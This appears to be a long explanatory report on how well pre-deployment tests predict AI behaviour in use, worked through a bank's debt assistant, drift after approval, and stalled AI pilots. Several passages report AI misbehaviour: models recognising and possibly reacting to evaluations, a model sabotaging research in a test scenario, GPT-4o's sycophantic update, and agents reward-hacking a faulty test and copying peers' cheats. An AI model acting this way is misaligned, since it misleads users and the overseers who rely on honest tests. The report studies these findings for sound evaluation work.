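Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. Several times, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model succeeded with the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real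 people did. How well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it to diagnose, and only weakly related to how often real people chose the wrong care.

A bank might well use simulated customers to test thousands of conversations cheaply. They could expose crude faults, such as a reply that quotes the wrong balance. But this experiment gives little reason to trust them to show which real customers will struggle.

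The Oxford trial was itself a controlled test. Its participants received £2.25 each and described symptoms they had read about rather than felt. A person in real pain might give a fuller account, or might panic and give a worse one. The trial shows that adding people to a test can greatly change its result, but it does not measure how often chatbots mislead real patients.

Its models are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and said it was unclear whether better models would lead to better results for users. One of them, a family doctor, later wrote that studies of newer versions suggested that the same problems remained, but did not name those studies. The article, *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, was published by Gavi, an international vaccine organisation.

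Researchers have tested newer systems in clinics. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a test in a primary care clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model. Because that trial studied trained staff, it does not show how well members of the public use a chatbot alone.

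Users' training may make a large difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students had spent years learning which symptoms matter and what the names of diseases mean, which probably helped them choose among the model's suggestions. The bank should therefore be careful about testing its assistant on its own collections staff, because they know what a hardship arrangement is and many customers don't.

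*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) identifies a related problem it calls the preformulation gap. Most tests of medical LLMs begin after somebody has turned a patient's worries into a clear account of symptoms. In practice, doctors do much of that work by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched their final diagnosis.

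The bank's requirement has the same gap. It applies only "if a customer mentions losing a job", so the assistant could pass every test without asking anyone whether their circumstances had changed. If a customer didn't mention a job loss and got no help, that would not count as a failure. The bank would need a second requirement that the assistant ask, and a test in which the customer reveals the job loss only when asked. It should also find out whether customers noticed the debt advice and understood that it was free.

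### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Test questions often have features that ordinary messages lack, such as tidy wording, invented names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If a model behaves differently when it detects these features, its test results will not predict its behaviour in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that detects a test could look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave well because someone is testing it, or behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

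There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones based on the numbers that six models compute internally while processing text. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, which is clearly better than guessing (0.5) but far from perfect (1.0).

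A probe can distinguish test prompts from ordinary prompts even if the model makes no use of the difference, because the prompts differ in length, topic and style, and the model's internal activity reflects all of these. The paper therefore separates what a model represents internally from what it expresses or does. It also notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported evaluation awareness in their own models, using different measures. Evaluation awareness seems to increase with model size, so a result from an old, small model may understate the problem in a new one.

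Anthropic has tried to translate a model's internal activity into readable text by having one model describe the activity and another try to reconstruct it from the description alone. According to a 2026 summary on the blog monkfrom.earth, this method detected signs of Claude being aware that it was being tested in 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a programming test, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Claude's written reasoning rarely mentioned this awareness, so a team that searched only that reasoning for phrases like "this is a test" would miss most of these cases.

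These figures concern whether models recognise tests, and showing that they then change their behaviour requires separate evidence. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about a review by international experts, states that some models "can alter their behaviour accordingly". To show this for a particular model, researchers would have to give it the same task with and without the signs of a test, or suppress its internal signal that it is being tested, and then compare its behaviour. Finding that a model behaves better in tests than in use would not be enough, because real tasks differ from tests in many other ways.

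Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on how fictional AIs behave. The finding shows that an artificial feature of a scenario can affect the result, but it doesn't prove evaluation awareness, since the model might accept a story without recognising a test.

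A simple version of this check doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. The bank could take 100 of its imaginary conversations and remove the signs of testing. Staff would replace "Test Customer 14" with an ordinary name, add typing errors and spread the facts over several messages, without changing what the customer reveals. If the assistant mentioned debt advice much less often in the new versions, the original score of 96% would be too optimistic, whether the model had recognised the test or merely struggled with untidy messages. The bank would not know which of these had happened.

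### Where tests do predict use

Some differences between tests and use turn out not to matter. One concern about medical tests is that doctors write the cases in more precise language than patients use. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested this by giving AI models the same cases in different registers, or styles of speaking, over 115,200 calls. The models included several of the strongest current ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. It found that the way the patient spoke did not alter the diagnosis. This was an equivalence study, which is designed to show that any difference is too small to matter. That is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

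This is consistent with the Oxford trial, though the two may seem to conflict. The trial's participants often left out facts and often failed to pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The newer study had no human users, so neither could happen. Together, the studies suggest that a tester should worry less about a patient's grammar than about whether the patient mentions the stiff neck. The newer result concerns diagnosis, though, and a debt assistant also has to judge tone and distress.

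Fraile Navarro's team found something similar when they kept the original wording of the 60 cases but removed the instructions about how to answer. The models gave acceptable answers in 80.6% of cases, compared with 81.4% in the original format. The instructions made little difference to the average, even though forcing models to choose a letter had completely changed some models' results on one asthma case. A test may therefore predict an average well and still be wrong about a particular kind of case. A bank that wants to protect a small group of vulnerable customers may find the average less useful than the results for that group.

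Tests are most likely to predict use when the system receives the same kind of input in both, nobody has to interpret the output, and the score directly measures what matters. The bank's assistant comes close to meeting these conditions when it offers payment plans, which must never fall outside the bank's limits. Staff can run it on thousands of past account records and check each proposed plan by arithmetic. They would still have to test how it responds to customers who argue or plead, because a persistent customer might persuade the model to make an exception. If ordinary software checked every plan against the limits before the customer saw it, the result would depend much less on what the customer typed. Staff have no comparable way to check whether a frightened customer understood that the debt advice was free.

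## How does behaviour change after a system has been approved?

Suppose the bank's risk committee approves the assistant in January, after tests that closely match real customers. The decision could be sound and still be a poor guide to the assistant's behaviour by June. The committee approved one version of the assistant, for the customers and hardship policy the bank had in January. All of these can change without anyone reviewing the approval.

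Engineers call such changes drift. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the correct answer to a given input, and adds that a provider may also update the model. The bank can change the system too, for example by editing the assistant's instructions.

| What changes | Common name | For the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Data drift | More customers write about hardship, and fewer ask for their balance |
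| The relation between an input and its correct answer | Concept drift | The bank extends payment holidays from three months to six, so "three months" becomes a wrong answer |
| The system itself | Model drift, if the model's behaviour changes | The vendor updates the model, or an engineer rewrites an instruction |

### How a change in customers raises the error rate

A system's expected error rate is a weighted sum over the groups it serves:

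E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here w is a group's share of all conversations, and e is the system's error rate for that group. The shares change when the mix of inputs changes, and the error rates change when the correct answers or the system itself changes.

Suppose the assistant answers 98% of routine questions correctly, but only 80% of questions about hardship. In January, 90% of conversations are routine. Interest rates then rise, more customers get into difficulty, and the share of routine conversations falls to 60%.

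| | Errors on routine questions | Errors on hardship questions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.90 × 2% = 1.8% | 0.10 × 20% = 2.0% | 3.8% |
| After the rise in rates | 0.60 × 2% = 1.2% | 0.40 × 20% = 8.0% | 9.2% |

The model is the same, and the assistant answers each kind of question as accurately as before. But wrong answers rise from 7,600 to 18,400 a month, out of 200,000 conversations. Rerunning the January test would still give an error rate of 3.8%, because the test still has nine routine questions for every hardship question.

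A change in the mix of questions can also hide a fault. If hardship questions fell to 5% of all questions while an update raised their error rate from 20% to 30%, the overall error rate would be 3.4%. This is lower than in January, even though the assistant has become worse for the customers most at risk. The committee should therefore set an error limit for each group as well as an overall one. Even then, the groups may be too broad. Higher interest rates might bring in self-employed customers with several debts, and the assistant might answer far fewer than 80% of their questions correctly.

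### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and quickly withdrew it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update was approved.

The company had checked the update in several ways:

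- **Automated tests** of subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- **Safety tests**, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- **An A/B test** suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

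None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems. Managers gave good quantitative results more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

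OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but did harm together. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it also depended on what users liked. The bank could make the same mistake, because a customer who writes "I'll sort it out next month" may give a high rating to an assistant that agrees.

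After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to explain the known limitations of even minor updates. It published these commitments within a week of the withdrawal, so they do not show how it handled later updates. Its account of the failure is more persuasive because it had little to gain from admitting that it overruled its own testers.

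A vendor can also make a product worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming agent to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep replies short. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could reproduce them.

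Any earlier test results for the models themselves would still have been accurate. The bank faces a similar situation whenever it edits its own instructions. For example, a request for shorter replies might be enough to make the assistant leave out debt advice.

### When the model's name stays the same

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of change in a language model. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on identifying primes among 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step and called almost every number composite, which would have scored very well on a test with few primes. Over the same period, GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

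The experiment shows that a newer version of a model can be worse at a particular task. People sometimes cite it as evidence that vendors secretly alter their models, but the two versions had different dates and were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Showing that a model has changed behind a fixed name requires comparing the model served under that name at different times.

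Vendors intend some model names to refer to different versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine model providers they studied also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each changing name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. One researcher scored the providers and a second checked the evidence, using only public information.

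The bank can avoid the most obvious problem by choosing a dated version, but this may not keep behaviour constant. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to act as investors and decide how much money to give a start-up. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. One dated version of GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026.

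Founders from elite universities got more money on both occasions, but their advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the amounts vary). An advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American names disappeared. If nothing had changed, differences this large across all nine effects would arise by chance about one time in 200. No single effect passed the strictest statistical test, so the evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular change. The 2025 data also did not include the model name that the vendor's system returned with each answer.

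Facchini could not repeat the audit on the other three models from 2025. Providers had retired two, and the third was no longer available through the same service. The notice periods in providers' documents ranged from none to six months. The models' successors also favoured founders from elite universities, so the first audit's general finding still held, but its details could mislead. DeepSeek's older model had favoured these founders mainly by giving them more money. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Anyone who rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

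Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues give the best indication of how often such changes happen. For more than four months, they sent hourly requests to 189 access points for models and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or slightly fewer than one per access point per year. All but three affected models with public parameters, which companies other than the developer often host. They found none at the 19 OpenAI access points. This does not contradict Facchini, because the tracking took place in 2025 and overlapped with only the first months of Facchini's year. The method detects only sudden, large shifts, and it cannot show what caused them or whether the replies got worse.

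Some changes make a system worse for its users and have mundane causes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware and has to check any infrastructure change on all of them, as it explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

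Larger reversals are possible too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's behaviour in conversations through the same interface in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team had run the August tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the vendor could point the model's name at updated versions, so a name tied to a dated version might have prevented this reversal.

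An overall score can miss a change in behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the behaviour of a fixed model version in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had begun refusing to answer two questions about veterinary cases. Similarly, the bank's assistant might still quote balances perfectly but start to avoid any mention of illness.

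### When people and other agents adapt

Even an unchanged system can have different effects once people get used to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists several reasons why tests before launch go out of date, including users who adapt to a system's outputs and new uses that nobody planned. OpenAI described one such use when it withdrew the GPT-4o update for flattering users. It noted that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in conversations of that kind, such as one about leaving a spouse, than in routine work.

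People can also work around a system. Facchini cites a 2021 study by Mejia and Parker of ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger's request. Mejia and Parker did not find the discrimination that earlier studies had documented at the request stage, but they did find it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. Auditors who checked only requests would have concluded that the change had worked.

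The bank's customers might learn from an online forum that typing "I've lost my job" leads to lower repayments. Some people who are still employed would then type it, making the phrase a weaker sign of hardship. This is concept drift, because the same message now calls for a different response. Collections staff might also change their behaviour. A reviewer who has approved 300 sensible payment plans may stop reading the next ones carefully, although the bank probably assumed careful review when it approved the system.

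AI agents can also influence one another, which will matter if the bank adds one agent to assess what customers can afford and another to write case notes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and main comparisons fixed in advance, using 20,111 agents and six models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the test and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to make the faulty test pass.

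Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated, and showed every agent the previous work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents with cheating neighbours might differ from the others in other ways, so the experiments that changed only what agents saw are better evidence of cause. When Vaid showed agents running on GPT-4.1 a record with one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 9% to 86%. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In the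 networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The 44% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem, and honest work could not pass the faulty test. All the networks also used the same model. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

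Even so, the experiments are a good reason not to approve agents only one at a time, because the same model with the same rule behaved very differently once it could see others' work. If the bank's agents could read earlier replies that passed its filter, they might copy one that mentioned debt advice but gave no real help.

### When does a system need a new approval?

The simplest rule is to set a fixed date for retesting. Facchini notes that New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and argues that changes in the model should trigger new audits instead. GPT-4.1's altered pattern supports that argument, but the bank can only act on changes it knows about, so it also needs a fixed date in case it misses one.

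Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for vendors and regulators to use when a system changes. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its behaviour would require the vendor to update its documents. A change to a component such as the instructions, filters or document search would require an entry in a public log. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that vendors could tune their models to the tests while behaviour drifted outside what the tests measure.

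The bank could adapt this idea by writing down in January what its approval assumes, then reopening the decision when an assumption fails. Its list might include:

- **The customers.** If the committee accepts an overall error rate of up to 5%, the January error rates allow hardship questions to reach one-sixth of all conversations. Staff can watch for this by counting topics, without judging any replies.
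- **The correct answers.** A new hardship policy or a change in the law makes some of the old test answers wrong, so staff must correct the test before they rerun it.
- **The system.** This covers the model version, instructions, documents, filters and tools.
- **The surroundings.** A new group of customers, a new use or another agent with access to the same files would count.
- **The results.** The error rate for any group rises above its limit, even if nobody knows why.

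One objection to re-testing every change is that it would stop all improvement. Suppose that, after the rise in interest rates, an update would cut errors on hardship questions from 20% to 12%. The assistant now handles 80,000 such questions a month, so each month of delay would mean 6,400 extra wrong answers. If the risk committee had to review every edit, engineers would make fewer edits, and some would be tempted to describe large changes as small ones.

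But a re-test can be much smaller than a new approval. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions, then inspecting the requests where the type of outcome has changed, such as from an answer to a referral to staff. These changes do not count as failures, because some may be improvements. Staff might need to read only 30 of the bank's 500 test conversations. They would also have to score some of the answers where the type of outcome has not changed, because the updated system may still answer a request but get it wrong.

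Some outcomes will change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that, in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. At those rates, between 14 and 35 of the 500 conversations would have different outcomes without any update. The bank should run the old version twice to measure its normal variation before attributing changes to the new one.

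Engineers can also make the results easier to interpret by changing one thing at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and instructions together as the riskiest kind of update, and advises testing each change separately before testing the two combined. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows why the combined test is necessary.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms automatically block a vendor's update until it meets written requirements. This works only while the vendor keeps the old version available, as some firms already need it to when new models break their workflows. With six months' notice that the old version will be withdrawn, the bank has time to test a replacement and adjust its instructions, but without notice it may have to choose between using an untested model and sending customers to staff. The contract should therefore specify the notice period.

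Anthropic's response to its three mistakes suggests that a company can test often and still release often. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It will also give changes that might make the agent less capable a longer trial period and release them gradually. This is easier for Anthropic than for the bank, since programming tests are often automatic.

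The bank can keep the cost down by having the committee set limits in advance and letting engineers release any change that stays within them. A new model would need the full set of tests and a gradual release, with engineers ready to restore the old version. If the assistant were giving out the wrong phone number for a debt charity, an engineer could correct it immediately and run the tests that afternoon.

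## Does missing evidence keep AI out of production?

Suppose the bank's assistant had done well in a proof of concept, a trial version built to show that an idea works technically, but had then waited a year for the risk committee's approval and never reached customers. A common explanation for such delays is that nobody can show the committee how the system will behave with real customers. If so, better testing would make AI safer and get more of it into use.

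The explanation combines three claims:

- Many AI projects stall after a successful proof of concept.
- The people who could approve them lack evidence of how the systems behave in use.
- Better evidence would change their decision.

Each claim could be true without the next. For example, the committee might know nothing about how the assistant behaves with real customers, but reject it because it costs more to run than it saves.

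### How many projects stall?

For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders involved in their companies' AI work. Only 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, although 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. For *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), the venture capital firm Madrona surveyed large companies that buy AI. More than a third had converted fewer than a quarter of their pilots, and just 1% had converted more than three-quarters.

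Other surveys suggest that the share of AI uses reaching production is rising. In *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), the research and advisory firm ISG found that 31% of the uses it studied had reached full production in 2025, double the share a year earlier. In *AI Moves from Pilots to Production*, the consultancy Bain found an increase in most categories of use and called it a "popular misconception" that AI does not get past the pilot stage.

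These surveys measure different things, so their results cannot be averaged. All four firms behind them also earn money from advising on AI or investing in it. Still, in every survey, most experiments had not reached production by 2025. Some had only just started. Others may have ended for good reasons, since a cheap pilot can expose a bad idea before a firm pays for an expensive launch. The pilots that matter here are those that worked but never reached production, and the published percentages do not separate them from the rest.

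In finance, too, AI is widely used but progress is slow. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, but only 40% had reached the two most advanced stages. Newer financial technology firms were more likely to have reached those stages than traditional institutions (47% compared with 30%).

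### The 95% figure

The most famous number on this subject comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which stated that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The report came from MIT NANDA, a project on AI agents that began at the MIT Media Lab. Newspapers turned the number into the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes how investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, although its findings did not quite amount to that.

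The researchers reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built or bought for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. Four-fifths of the organisations had therefore never run a pilot. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours pointed out in a 2026 critique that a quarter of those that had run one succeeded, which makes the failure rate for pilots 75% on the report's own figures.

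The 5% figure depends on a demanding definition of success. A tool counted only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit, so a tool that staff used every day but only broke even could count as a failure. Elsewhere, the report uses the same 5% for tools that simply reached production. The figure also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, for which about 83% of pilots led to implementation.

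The sample was also small. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 others and reviewed 300 public AI projects. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would mean two or three organisations. If it was three of the 52, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, even with a random sample. Technology analysts at Futuriom complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) that the report disclosed very little about who took part or how the researchers collected the data. MIT NANDA describes the figures only as "directionally accurate".

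The authors also had an interest in the result, because they worked on AI agents and concluded that companies needed tools that remember and learn, such as agents. Wiblin's employer encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, so it also has a reason to dislike claims that AI is overhyped. But readers can check the main criticism themselves by dividing five by 20.

The report is more useful on why pilots stopped. When the researchers asked executives and users to rate common obstacles, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of model output came second. The second result is hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion that model quality is not what holds AI back. It does not clearly support the missing-evidence explanation either, because users who find a tool unreliable after trying it already have some evidence that it performs badly.

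### What firms told the regulators

When the FCA proposed a programme for testing AI in live markets, respondents described a problem that the FCA's feedback statement of September 2025 calls "Proof of Concept (PoC) paralysis". Many firms said that their proofs of concept often had technical merit but failed to progress because of concerns such as regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills. Neither of these is a lack of evidence about how the AI behaves, but respondents still saw live testing as a possible way to get proofs of concept into production.

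One difficulty was deciding what result is good enough. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether a firm should require 95%, and how the answer should vary between uses. They also asked whether an AI system is ready once it matches the existing human process or must do much better. In their experience, risk committees understand privacy and security, but accuracy is less well defined. Without explicit guidance, firms tend to be cautious or leave the decision to internal bodies, which may focus too much on the worst case.

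Another concern was personal liability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a senior manager has to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the area they run. A few respondents said the vagueness of this phrase slows approval, because managers fear the personal consequences if the AI goes wrong. The bank's head of collections might wonder whether 500 invented conversations and a monthly sample of real ones would be enough. More test results would not answer that question unless someone also specified how much testing was reasonable.

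One firm added that, anecdotally, people expect AI to be perfect or nearly perfect, even when it should do better than a human reasonably could. This expectation can lead the bank to reject an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Suppose the assistant fails to mention debt advice to 4% of customers who need it, while staff fail to mention it to 9%. For every 10,000 such customers, rejecting the assistant because of its 400 failures would leave 900 without the advice. Some extra caution can still make sense, because staff make scattered mistakes, whereas the assistant might fail every customer who describes a problem in a certain way.

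The feedback statement is weak evidence of how common any of this is. It summarises opinions, which the FCA does not endorse, and gives their frequency in words such as "many" and "a few" instead of numbers. Most of the 67 responses came from outside the regulated firms, and the respondents included Advai and Safe Intelligence, which sell AI testing. The FCA had also asked for views on a testing programme, so people who see testing as the solution were more likely to reply. The statement rarely shows whether a comment came from a bank or from a company that wants to sell to banks.

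The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) avoids part of this problem, because only regulated firms took part in the three discussions, held in late 2025. Participants said that their "second-line" risk functions, the staff who independently check what business teams do, were cautious about AI and that this might delay its deployment. They suggested that the caution came from a shortage of expertise and a wish to show comprehensively that the firm was meeting supervisors' expectations. Several said that the traditional approach to checking a model, which emphasises how it turns inputs into outputs, would not work for increasingly complex AI. Some wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the whole system's results.

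This is the most direct support for the claim that approvers lack the evidence they need. It is limited, because participants described delays rather than abandoned projects and disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules or guidance, whereas many respondents to the FCA wanted more direction. Participants may have been more polite about the existing rules because their regulators were present.

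Some large firms also worry that regulators will hold AI to an impossible standard. In *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asked the FCA to weigh the overall risks and benefits instead of "expecting zero defects". This request doesn't show that the FCA holds such an expectation. TheCityUK's members disagreed about whether more guidance would help, because some feared that examples would harden into rules. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to keep its senior managers regime unchanged but clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

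### Other reasons for a project to stop

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked organisations about their main difficulties in adopting AI and let them choose more than one. The table combines the six most common answers from financial firms with the six most common from AI vendors.

| Difficulty | Financial firms (344) | AI vendors (145) |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent | 41% | 30% |
| Availability and quality of data | 40% | 66% |
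| Money and resources | 29% | Not in top six |
| Technology and infrastructure | 28% | 45% |
| Measuring impact and financial return | 24% | 32% |
| Regulation and law | 23% | 24% |
| Strategy and support from leaders | Not in top six | 34% |

Neither list includes evidence of how a system behaves, although it may not have been one of the options. Data and talent were also the two main barriers in the centre's 2020 survey, before language models had spread through the industry. Any new difficulty in testing these models therefore cannot explain obstacles that firms already faced in 2020. Vendors blame data much more often than financial firms do, perhaps because they see many clients' records or because blaming the customer is convenient.

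Integration is another plausible cause. A proof of concept for the bank's assistant might use a spreadsheet of 200 copied accounts, while the live version needs current balances from a system built in the 1990s. In Madrona's survey, difficulty with integration was the most common reason pilots did not convert, followed by security, privacy and compliance. "Didn't work as promised" came sixth. Madrona invests in technology companies and would prefer an answer that doesn't fault the technology, but Deloitte reached a similar conclusion. It found that infrastructure, integration, security and maintenance are much more complex in live use than in a controlled pilot, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI trials flopping due to lack of dedication, says Deloitte* (2026).

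Some projects may stop simply because they are not worth the money. Among financial firms, 40% told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that AI had raised their profits, and 43% reported no change. Firms that reported no change may still have benefited, because 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, said the value of AI was hard to measure.

Firms may therefore lack evidence both of how their AI systems behave and of whether those systems benefit the business. The bank could know from a careful trial that its assistant reliably mentions debt advice, and still not know whether it reduces costs or arrears. A better fairness test would not persuade a finance director who rejects the assistant for that reason. The bank could answer both questions with a live trial, but only if it planned to measure both from the start.

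Legal uncertainty also covers several problems. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) found that firms liked the existing principles but wanted to know how they applied to particular uses of AI. It also reported that guidance was scattered and that smaller firms found it harder to get help from regulators. Participants in the Bank of England's discussions mentioned slow contract negotiations with AI vendors and the time needed for data protection assessments. These delays would remain even if the assistant performed perfectly, but more evidence could help with some of them. The government's plan proposes a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors check vendors' AI so that each firm doesn't have to repeat the same work.

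The categories in these surveys can also conceal missing evidence. "Compliance" might mean that a compliance officer asked for test results and nobody had any. "Talent" might mean that nobody knew how to design the test, and "data" that the bank had no marked conversations to test with. The surveys therefore don't establish whether missing evidence is a major or minor cause of stalled projects. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual projects and read the approvers' written reasons for rejecting them.

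### Firms that go ahead anyway

Missing evidence does not appear to reliably keep AI out of production. As an earlier section described, 15 of 20 teams with agents in production or in pilots with real users had no formal benchmark. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 74% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for customer support.

British figures also suggest that firms use AI before they fully understand it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the FCA, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of these firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used. They may still have evidence of how their systems behave, because a firm can measure how often a system makes mistakes without knowing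 how it works. The survey is two years old, and large general-purpose models accounted for only 17% of the uses it recorded. Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the two regulators have been running a new survey, with results expected by the end of 2026.

IT Brief UK reported on a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, in which 57% of business leaders said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. They also said that rushed deployments had caused projects to stall or fail. If so, some of the projects in other surveys may have stalled because companies were too hasty at the start, rather than too cautious at the end.

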